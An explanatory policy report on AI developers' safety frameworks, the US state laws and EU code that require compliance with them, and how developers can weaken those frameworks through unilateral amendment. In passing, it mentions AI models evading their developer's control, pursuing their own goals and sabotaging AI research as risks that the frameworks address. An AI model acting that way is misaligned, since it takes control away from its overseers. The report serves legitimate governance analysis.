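# Unilateral revision of AI safety frameworks that the law relies on

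## Company safety frameworks and the laws that refer to them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what protective measures it will take if it finds them. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and the European Union has a voluntary code with similar provisions. Each developer still writes its own framework and can amend it.

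In a hypothetical case, a statute requires every large developer to comply with its own safety framework. One developer's framework requires two employees to approve every access to a model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters, which a thief could copy and run) once the model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. In March, the company's tests suggest that its next model will reach that level, but the approval system will not be ready for months. In April, the company publishes a new framework without the two-person rule, and in May the model reaches the level. The company now fully complies with the law, although the same model and security would have violated it under the March framework.

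### What a framework contains

A framework centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for specified safeguards once a model reaches them. The developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. The safeguards cover security, deployment and monitoring, with measures such as restricting access to the model's weights or filtering users' requests. Governance provisions set out who in the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, who approves a release and how the framework itself may change.

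The oldest example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic had to upgrade to its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) standards for security and deployment once a model reached certain thresholds. It planned to meet the deployment standard in four layers: access rules that vary with how far it trusts the user, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions). Its security plans included having several people authorise access to the model's weights. Anthropic called these plans non-binding, so it had to meet the standards but could change its plans for doing so.

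A threshold takes effect only when the developer judges that a model has reached it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model that pursues its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic added that the threshold was becoming increasingly hard to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. A less careful company could avoid a safeguard by deciding a close case in its own favour, without amending its framework. Amending the framework goes further, because the change also applies to every later model.

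### From company policy to law

The early company frameworks and commitments were not legally binding. The first version of Anthropic's framework took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical risk in several categories and barred the release of any model that still scored above medium after safeguards. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

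California's legislature first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts instead. Its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. SB 53 dropped several of the earlier bill's requirements, including compulsory shutdown capabilities, annual audits and duties that began before training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

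In SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The act requires frameworks from large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year.

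Something similar happened in New York. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it, prohibited the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state set that standard, and companies could not change it. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's wording and has no such prohibition. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former size, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

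Illinois's governor signed the third such law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies a yearly audit by an independent third party as the law's main new feature.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The European Commission released a Code of Practice in July 2025 that describes how they can do this. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing is voluntary but brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a provider that follows the Code complies with the Act. Signatories must write a framework that covers at least four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; harmful manipulation). The framework must also define in advance the level of risk the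 provider will accept, which the provider chooses itself.

| Instrument | Start of the framework duty | Largest penalty for breaking one's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
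| EU Code of Practice | On signing; the underlying rules of the AI Act apply from 2 August 2025 | None in the Code itself; the AI Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike |

### Why legislators let developers write the rules

Food and chemical regulators had companies write their own safety plans long before AI laws did. The standard account of this approach is Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). It requires a firm to study its own hazards, write down how it will control them and, in the stricter versions, carry out the plan. A food processor, for instance, identifies the points in its production line where contamination could enter and sets controls there. A regulator can instead prescribe a technology, such as a filter, or a result, such as an emissions limit. A plant's managers know it better than any inspector does, and Coglianese and Lazer argued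 that management-based regulation suits industries whose firms differ too much for one technical rule and whose results the regulator cannot easily measure.

Frontier AI fits that description. Few people outside the companies know how to test a new model for dangerous capabilities, and the catastrophes at issue have not happened, so nobody can measure them. Technical rules also go out of date quickly. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom wrote that any effective regulatory framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The Assembly committee described the problem as an evidence dilemma: early measures may prove useless, but waiting for proof may leave no time to act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interprets SB 53 as an answer to this dilemma. The law lets companies design their own risk management,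 requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims.

These are good reasons for a developer to write the first draft and for somebody to be able to revise it quickly, but weaker reasons for letting the developer revise it alone. A company's engineers may know best whether a test has become obsolete, but the company also pays for the safeguard that the test would trigger, and outsiders who know less will struggle to spot a self-serving change. Verification alone does not solve this problem, because an inspector who compares the company's conduct with its framework in the invented example will find a perfect match in both March and May.

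California's government has since moved some way towards that view. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) propose that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, with compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom, who signed SB 53, presents the recommendations as strengthening California's existing laws. The legislature has not yet enacted any of the recommendations.

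### Three ways a state duty can depend on a framework

The law depends on a safety framework most directly when it requires the company to comply with it. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, risks from the company's internal use of its models, and how the company will update the framework. In the committee's summary of the July 2025 draft, developers had to write, implement and publish a protocol. The enacted text adds the duty to comply and makes failure to comply a ground for a civil penalty.

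The statute itself defines catastrophic risk, so a developer cannot redefine it. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. But the act does not specify how capable a model must be before the risk counts as present, or which safeguards must follow. The developer's framework answers those questions, and when the developer deletes an answer, it no longer has a duty to honour it. The Illinois audit has the same limit. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its framework, but the statute gives the auditor no stricter text to measure the company against.

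Some reporting duties depend on what a developer's framework contains. When a large frontier developer deploys a new model in California, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out "pursuant to" its framework, their results, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements. New York and Illinois use nearly identical wording. If the developer drops an evaluation from its framework, it has one fewer assessment to summarise, and the public learns less even though the reporting rule has not changed. By contrast, a developer must report critical safety incidents whatever its framework contains, because the legislature defined those incidents in the statute (an injury after a company loses control of a model is one of them).

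The remaining form is the government trigger, a rule that requires or allows a public body to act once a model reaches a stated capability. If the legislature takes that capability level from the developer's framework, the developer changes the state's powers as well as its own duties when it amends the framework. Suppose an agency may inspect any laboratory whose model has crossed the laboratory's own threshold for biological weapons. If the laboratory then raises the threshold above the model's capability, the agency loses its right to enter, even though nothing else has changed. SB 53 contains no such trigger. California's recommendations of November 2026 come closer, since they would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement ties neither power to a company's thresholds,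 so a developer's influence over them would depend largely on whose definitions a bill adopted.

### Fixed and moving references

A law that depends on an outside document can refer to it in two ways. A fixed reference ties the law to one dated version, so a state that adopts the 2023 edition of an electrical code keeps the 2023 rules until it adopts another edition. A moving reference ties the law to whatever version is in force at the time. US federal agencies must use a fixed reference when they build a private standard into a regulation. The reason is partly constitutional, because a legislature that accepts all future revisions in advance lets somebody else write law, and some state courts have refused to allow this.

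The American duties to comply with a framework are moving references, which means they apply to whichever version is current. None of the three statutes names a version, and all three require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. There is a sound case for this approach. Anthropic listed eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and some of the changes only clarified ambiguous wording. A fixed reference can also keep a poor test in force. In 2024, Anthropic reported replacing the placeholder tasks that its policy named for testing a model's autonomy with an evaluation it considered stronger, although the policy arguably required an amendment first. A law tied to the 2023 text might have penalized the improvement.

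The European Code has the same feature, though it is easier to miss. Under its first commitment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories create, implement and update a framework. CSET argued that because providers define their risk tiers beforehand, they cannot adjust their tolerance just before they release a model. This holds only if the tiers do not change, so the protection depends on how strict the rules on updating are.

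A law that adopts a standards body's text also hands over some power, but to a committee with varied interests. The committee behind an electrical code typically includes manufacturers, insurers and inspectors. Its revisions bind every firm in the trade, and no single firm can remove a rule when it becomes expensive. A company writes its own safety framework, which binds no one else, so the framework is more like a contract with the state that the company can rewrite on its own.

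California's legislature knew how to guard a reference to an outside text, because SB 53 does so for federal requirements on reporting incidents. The act lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of California's reporting rules. The federal requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. If they stop meeting that test, the office must revoke the designation, and California's rules apply again. The act sets no such test for a developer's framework, so a new version must cover the ten subjects but does not have to be as strict as the version it replaces.

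## What current law requires when a framework changes

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to describe how it updates its safety framework, review the framework every year, and publish and justify any "material modification" within 30 days. New York and Illinois have enacted nearly the same wording. The EU's Code of Practice covers more changes and sets a shorter deadline. None of the four requires a developer to get permission before weakening its framework.

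### California's rules, part by part

Subdivision (a), as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including the framework's own revision (item (a)(6)). The developer must describe how it approaches "revisiting and updating" the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. It must also describe how it decides when a change to an existing model is large enough to require a new transparency report, the public document that summarises a model's risk assessments. A developer that amends this part of its framework can therefore change how it makes later amendments and when a modified model requires a new report.

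Subdivision (b) requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", but the developer decides what is appropriate. It does not have to publish a review that leads to no change, and it may amend the framework as often as it likes between reviews. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

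Subdivision (e) prohibits a large frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it implements its framework or whether it complies with it. A similar ban covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The developer must show both, so an honest but careless claim is not exempt. The California State Assembly's analysis lists this exception among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

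The ban on false statements applies to the justification for an amendment, because a justification is a statement about how the company manages risk. The act sets no other standard for the justification. A company could satisfy the wording of subdivision (b) by writing that it removed a safeguard to release a model on schedule. If it instead claimed that new tests had shown the safeguard to be unnecessary, when no such tests existed, it would risk violating subdivision (e).

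A developer may also redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it weakened its defences against the theft of model weights, it might use redactions to hide part of the change. It would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as it safely could, and keep the full text for five years. Section 22757.12 does not require it to send the full text to the state.

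The section also doesn't require advance notice, since the 30 days begin when the developer makes the change. The developer needs no approval from the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services or anyone else. The same procedure applies whether the change makes the framework stricter or weaker.

### What counts as a material modification

The 30-day rule depends on the word "material", which SB 53 does not define. In American securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. By analogy, a change to a framework would be material if an informed reader would consider it important in judging how the company controls catastrophic risk. A developer could argue for a narrower test that covers only changes that make a catastrophe more likely. Under that test, a company that sincerely believed a safeguard was useless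 could delete it without telling anyone, even though outsiders would want to check that belief.

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's law. Correcting the typo in its promise of "27/7/365" incident response would not be a material change under any test, but deleting the whole category of loss-of-control risk would be material under any sensible one.

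Other edits could look minor but have large effects. OpenAI's second tier of chemical and biological risk covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Changing that year to 2025 would alter only one digit, but it would raise the threshold, because a new model would have to help novices more than the capable AI models already available in 2025. A materiality test would catch this change if it were based on the edit's effect on the company's duties rather than on its length.

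OpenAI's framework includes a list of security measures, which OpenAI calls non-exhaustive. The list gives multi-party approval as an example of the access controls that protect unreleased weights. If OpenAI deleted that example, it could argue that it had removed an illustration and not a commitment. But a reader who had relied on the passage would still want to know whether one employee could now access the weights alone.

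OpenAI also warns that most of its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". Such a warning gives a developer only a weak argument that any later change was expected and therefore immaterial, because a reader who knows that a threshold may change still does not know what the new threshold is.

The developer first decides whether a change is material, and an error in its own favour may be hard to detect. If it classifies a change as immaterial, the 30-day rule does not require it to publish the new wording or explain the change. The general duty in subdivision (a) to publish the framework gives some protection, since a company that works from an unpublished text for long enough can hardly claim to have published its framework. But that duty has no deadline for replacing an outdated version.

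### Which text binds the developer before publication

Suppose a developer's published framework requires an outside laboratory to test the misuse filters of any model that reaches the framework's threshold for biological weapons. On 1 March 2027, the developer's executives adopt an amended framework that makes the outside test optional. On 3 March, they skip the test and deploy a model that has reached the threshold. On 31 March, they publish the new framework and a justification.

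The developer met the publication deadline, because 31 March is the thirtieth day after the change. But for most of March, the public could use the model while the company's website displayed a framework that did not permit its release. Whether the deployment was lawful depends on which version of the framework bound the company on 3 March.

If a revision takes effect when the company adopts it, the new text bound the company from 1 March, and the deployment complied with it. The wording of subdivision (b) supports this reading. A developer that "makes" a material modification must publish "the modified" framework, which suggests that the modification exists before publication. The New York State Senate's text also defines a framework as "documented" protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI describes its own framework under California's act in the same terms. A company can document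 a protocol and put it into practice before publishing it. The company's lawyers would add that legislators could have required every change to wait for publication, but instead allowed 30 days.

On a publication reading, the old text bound the company until 31 March, so the deployment broke the law. Subdivision (a) requires the developer to write, implement, comply with and publish "a frontier AI framework". All four verbs have the same object, so the document a company follows should be the one it publishes. This reading also suits the act's purpose. The legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency" in the findings, which AGORA reproduces, and outsiders cannot check a company's compliance with a text they cannot read.

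Under the publication reading, the 30-day period still has a function, because it limits how long a developer's internal framework can differ from its published one. Without a deadline, a developer could adopt a new framework internally and leave the old one on its website for a year. While the two differ, the developer would have to keep meeting the requirements in the published version.

The developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the deployment on 3 March, summarising the steps it took to fulfil its framework's requirements. If the report said only that the company had followed its framework, readers would look at the version on the website and conclude that the outside test had taken place. That statement could be misleading even if the adoption reading is correct. The good-faith exception would be a doubtful defence, because the company knew that its readers had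 only the old text. The company could avoid this problem by disclosing in the report that it had amended the framework two days earlier, but it would then lose most of the advantage of waiting to publish the amended version.

The wording of the 30-day rule slightly favours the adoption reading, while the purpose of the act favours the publication reading. The statute does not resolve the conflict. Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation, so an answer that binds developers would have to come from a court in such a suit or from the legislature.

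The choice of reading matters less because a developer can avoid the dispute by publishing sooner. If the company in the example had posted its new framework on the morning of 3 March and deployed the model that afternoon, the deployment would have complied on either reading. The publication reading would end a period of secrecy of up to 30 days, but it would give outsiders no time to object before a weaker rule took effect.

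### When a company's own amendment procedure binds it

A developer may nevertheless have restricted its own power to update its framework. Item (a)(6) requires the framework to describe how the developer updates it, and subdivision (a) requires the developer to comply with the framework. Together, these provisions may legally require the developer to follow the update procedure it describes.

Suppose a framework states that a board committee must approve any change to a capability threshold. California's statute does not require such approval, but if the chief executive raises a threshold without asking the committee, the company has violated its own framework and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The company can abolish the committee's role, but only by following the existing procedure.

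Item (a)(6) does not specify who must take part in an amendment, how long they must consider it or what evidence they need, so how much it restricts a developer depends on how the developer drafted its procedure. A company that promises only to update its framework "as appropriate" can hardly violate that promise.

Section 7.1 of OpenAI's framework is more specific. The company names seven possible sources of a proposal:

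- its Safety Advisory Group
- the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness
- the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer
- the general counsel
- executive leadership

OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. OpenAI promises to present material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It also promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of the update, with the changes and its justifications for material updates.

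If section 7.1 binds OpenAI, the company would violate California's law if it never presented a material update to the committee, or if it published the new text but left its justification out of the changelog. These duties are modest. OpenAI promises to present material updates to the two boards, but not to obtain their approval. Section 7.1 also sets no date for the presentation, so the company could argue that it may adopt an update first and show it to the boards later. And because the procedure applies only to material updates, treating a change as immaterial would keep it from both the boards and the public.

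The 30 days in section 7.1 run from "the update", which suggests that OpenAI considers an update complete before it publishes the text. This fits the adoption reading, but a developer's description of its own practice does not determine what the statute requires.

Section 7.2 adds a yearly assessment of whether the framework is still adequate. OpenAI's legal department considers factors such as changes in the law, model capabilities and available safeguards, as well as incidents elsewhere in the industry. The company must therefore carry out the assessment, but it does not have to reach any particular result.

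The California act penalizes a company for failing to comply with its framework, but it does not state whether an amendment takes effect if the company broke its own procedure in adopting it. If the amendment takes effect, the company pays for one violation and then operates under the weaker text. If it does not, the old safeguard still binds the company, and each later release without that safeguard might be a further violation, which would make the company's own procedure a much stronger restraint.

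### Penalties for breaking the rules

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets penalties for large frontier developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalties apply when a developer fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a false statement, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework.

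A company could be penalized for several mistakes in amending its framework. If it adopts a material change on 1 March and publishes it on 5 April, it has missed the deadline. If it publishes on time but omits the justification, the publication does not comply. If it stops applying a safeguard before it changes the text, it has violated its framework. But a company that follows the procedure faces no penalty for weakening its framework, however large the reduction in safety.

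The California provision does not explain how to count violations. If a company releases three models without a test that its framework requires for each release, a court might find three violations, or only one because the company made a single decision to abandon the test. Either way, the penalty is small for companies of this size. The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The penalty alone is unlikely to deter a developer from skipping a safeguard if doing so lets it release an important model weeks earlier. Bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law might be a stronger deterrent.

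New York and Illinois set a maximum penalty of $3 million for later violations. This gives a company somewhat more reason to correct a mistake, but the penalty is still a minor expense for a very large company.

Private parties cannot enforce any of the three acts. In California and Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. New York lets its Attorney General sue and rules out a private right of action. A customer, competitor or campaign group that believes a developer is following the wrong version of its framework has to persuade the state to sue.

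### New York, Illinois and the European Code

New York's rule on amendments has the same two parts as California's, a yearly review and publication of material modifications within 30 days. New York's requirements for the framework's content are slightly stricter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. An amendment procedure that consists of one sentence reserving the right to update the framework as needed could therefore be harder to defend in New York, because it gives no detail about how the company makes changes.

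The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's verb again and keeps the 30-day rule. Its yearly outside audit will also cover compliance with that rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. The shared wording lets a company use one framework in all three states, so once all three laws are in force, the company can weaken its duties in every one of them with a single amendment.

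The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to document every update to their frameworks, even one they consider immaterial. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most advanced models. Under Measure 1.3 of the Code's safety chapter, a signatory must attach a changelog describing how and why it changed the framework, with a version number and a date. Under Measure 1.4, it must give the AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

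| Regime | Changes covered | What the developer must produce | Deadline and recipient | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Material modifications | Modified framework and justification | Public, within 30 days | At least once a year |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Material modifications | Modified framework and justification | Public, within 30 days | At least once a year |
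| Illinois, from 1 January 2028 | Material modifications | Modified framework and justification | Public, within 30 days | At least once a year |
| EU Code | Every update | Updated framework with changelog, version number and date | AI Office, within five business days of confirmation | Every 12 months after a model enters the market, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt the framework or the signatory's adherence to it |

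In the March example, a signatory that confirmed its new framework on Monday 1 March would have to give the AI Office access by Monday 8 March. That is more than three weeks before the Californian deadline for publication, but five days after the deployment. The public might see less, because the Code requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their frameworks only "as necessary". OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as this summary.

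The five days begin when the signatory confirms an update, and the signatory has some influence over that date. Measure 1.1 requires each framework to describe how the company will update it and determine that an updated version is confirmed. This resembles California's item (a)(6) but also requires the company to identify when an update becomes final. A clear definition of confirmation would remove much of the uncertainty in the March example. If a company defines confirmation as publication, for instance, it cannot easily claim that an unpublished text was already in force.

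The Code requires a signatory to confirm its original framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Measure 1.3 sets no such interval for updates, so a signatory could argue that it may confirm an amendment and release a new model on the same day.

The European Code also specifies more of what a review must cover. A signatory must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, and record every time it has not followed its framework since the last assessment, and why. California requires a review but does not specify what a developer must examine. A signatory to the Code must also reassess its framework early if, for example, a serious incident or a change in a model's capabilities suggests that the model's risks are no longer acceptable. The Code calls for frameworks to remain "at least state-of-the-art", which might limit how far a signatory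 can weaken one.

### The position in December 2026

Of the three state framework duties, only California's was in force in December 2026, so New York and Illinois could not yet penalise a developer for mishandling an amendment. New York's act lets a state office write implementing rules, which could clarify what counts as a material modification.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws without passing a statute. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) traces these attempts. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the U.S. Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House released a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal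 rules impliedly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states were still acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

The bill most relevant to framework amendments is the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply above the same computing threshold as the state laws. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including risk transparency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This could prevent California from fixing its own amendment rule. For example, a requirement to announce changes before they take effect would probably count as a new transparency obligation.

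One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a different rule on 19 November. Under her outline, the federal act would override weaker state laws but not those that protect the public more. California could then require advance notice or approval, as long as its law counted as more protective overall. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear who would make that comparison or whether they would compare whole laws or single provisions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory frameworks, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

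A federal law could also change what developers must do in Illinois without overriding the state's act. Illinois lets a developer satisfy the whole act by complying with federal rules that the state's emergency management agency has designated, whereas New York limits this option to incident reporting. The federal rules must be substantially equivalent to the Illinois act in how they address catastrophic risk, and at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting and independent audits. No condition specifically covers how a developer changes its framework. The agency might therefore designate federal rules that are looser on amendments, and a developer that chose to comply with them would no longer have to follow the 30-day rule in Illinois.

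## What developers have changed in their frameworks since 2023

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two safety frameworks in 2023, and both have rewritten theirs since. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions up to 8 July 2026. OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. In these revisions, the companies removed commitments, narrowed safeguards, stopped tracking some risks and made some requirements depend on what competitors do. They also added requirements, most of which oblige them to publish information or consult someone.

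These revisions mostly changed voluntary policies, because California's act did not apply until January 2026 and both companies now keep a separate document for legal compliance. They are still good evidence of how developers use their power to amend frameworks, since the state laws leave developers almost as free to do so as before.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments, which tied each capability threshold to a stricter AI Safety Level. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop work on a model if its safeguards were not ready.

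Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry go further. At each capability threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic hopes to promote these recommendations by example and through policy work, but it does not commit to following them if other companies do not.

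Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compared the old and new versions of Anthropic's safety policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The old policy's ASL-4 security standard corresponded to Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could protect its model weights from theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 moved the level from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. The old policy also specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, while the new one specifies them only for the next level.

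In a post explaining the change, Anthropic said its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the uncertain evidence persuaded few of them. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic further argued that one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels without help.

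In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

These reasons support some parts of the change better than others. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible" to show how hard the higher levels would be. But the standard it turned into a recommendation was Level 4, which could be achievable even if Level 5 is not. The ambiguity of the thresholds explains why they failed to build a consensus. It is a weaker reason to drop a protective commitment, because Anthropic reports that it had applied the safeguards as a precaution in doubtful cases, at reasonable cost.

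Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published his own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day that version was released. He predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

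Williams and Freund report a further justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any framework in which the developer assesses its own models has this problem. Anthropic reduced the incentive by reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold. It could instead have kept the consequences and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

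The GovAI researchers disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They found that Anthropic had not weakened any of its existing mitigations, only its commitment to adopt stronger ones later. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred a candid policy to a promise the company would not keep. They nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because visibly breaking a promise to pause would attract more scrutiny from the public, and possibly from regulators, than admitting a high risk in a report and defending the release anyway. They also feared that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

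Some critics said that Anthropic had made its promise appear more binding than it was, and they lost trust in its other commitments. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. It is hard to argue from the policy's text that Anthropic broke a promise, because Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy, and a footnote let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. But Anthropic had encouraged people to read the promise as more binding. When it loosened several other rules in October 2024, its changelog said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader could reasonably conclude that the details of the policy might change but that commitment would stay.

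In exchange, Anthropic took on two new publishing duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. In it, the company explains why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and describes any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. By 2 April 2026, it had reported meeting two of these goals, including one to launch research projects on unusually strong security.

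Anthropic thus replaced a limit on its conduct with a promise to tell the public more about that conduct. The value of this change depends on who checks the information. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

Anthropic posted a redline, a copy with every alteration marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for version 3.0, its largest revision since the first. The changelog entry for that version only describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the explanatory post. Outsiders had to compare the old and new versions themselves to find the changes that the post left out.

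### Narrower safeguards and looser tests

A much smaller edit, on 14 May 2025, narrowed Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which specifies the kinds of thieves the company must be able to keep away from its model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the ASL-3 standards.

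Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological and chemical threat at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (one trick that defeats the filters for almost any request) was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought so few employees were capable of stealing a model that they did not add much to the risk. The other threshold that called for ASL-3 security concerned automated AI research, where the main danger was sabotage by the model itself, which can happen without theft.

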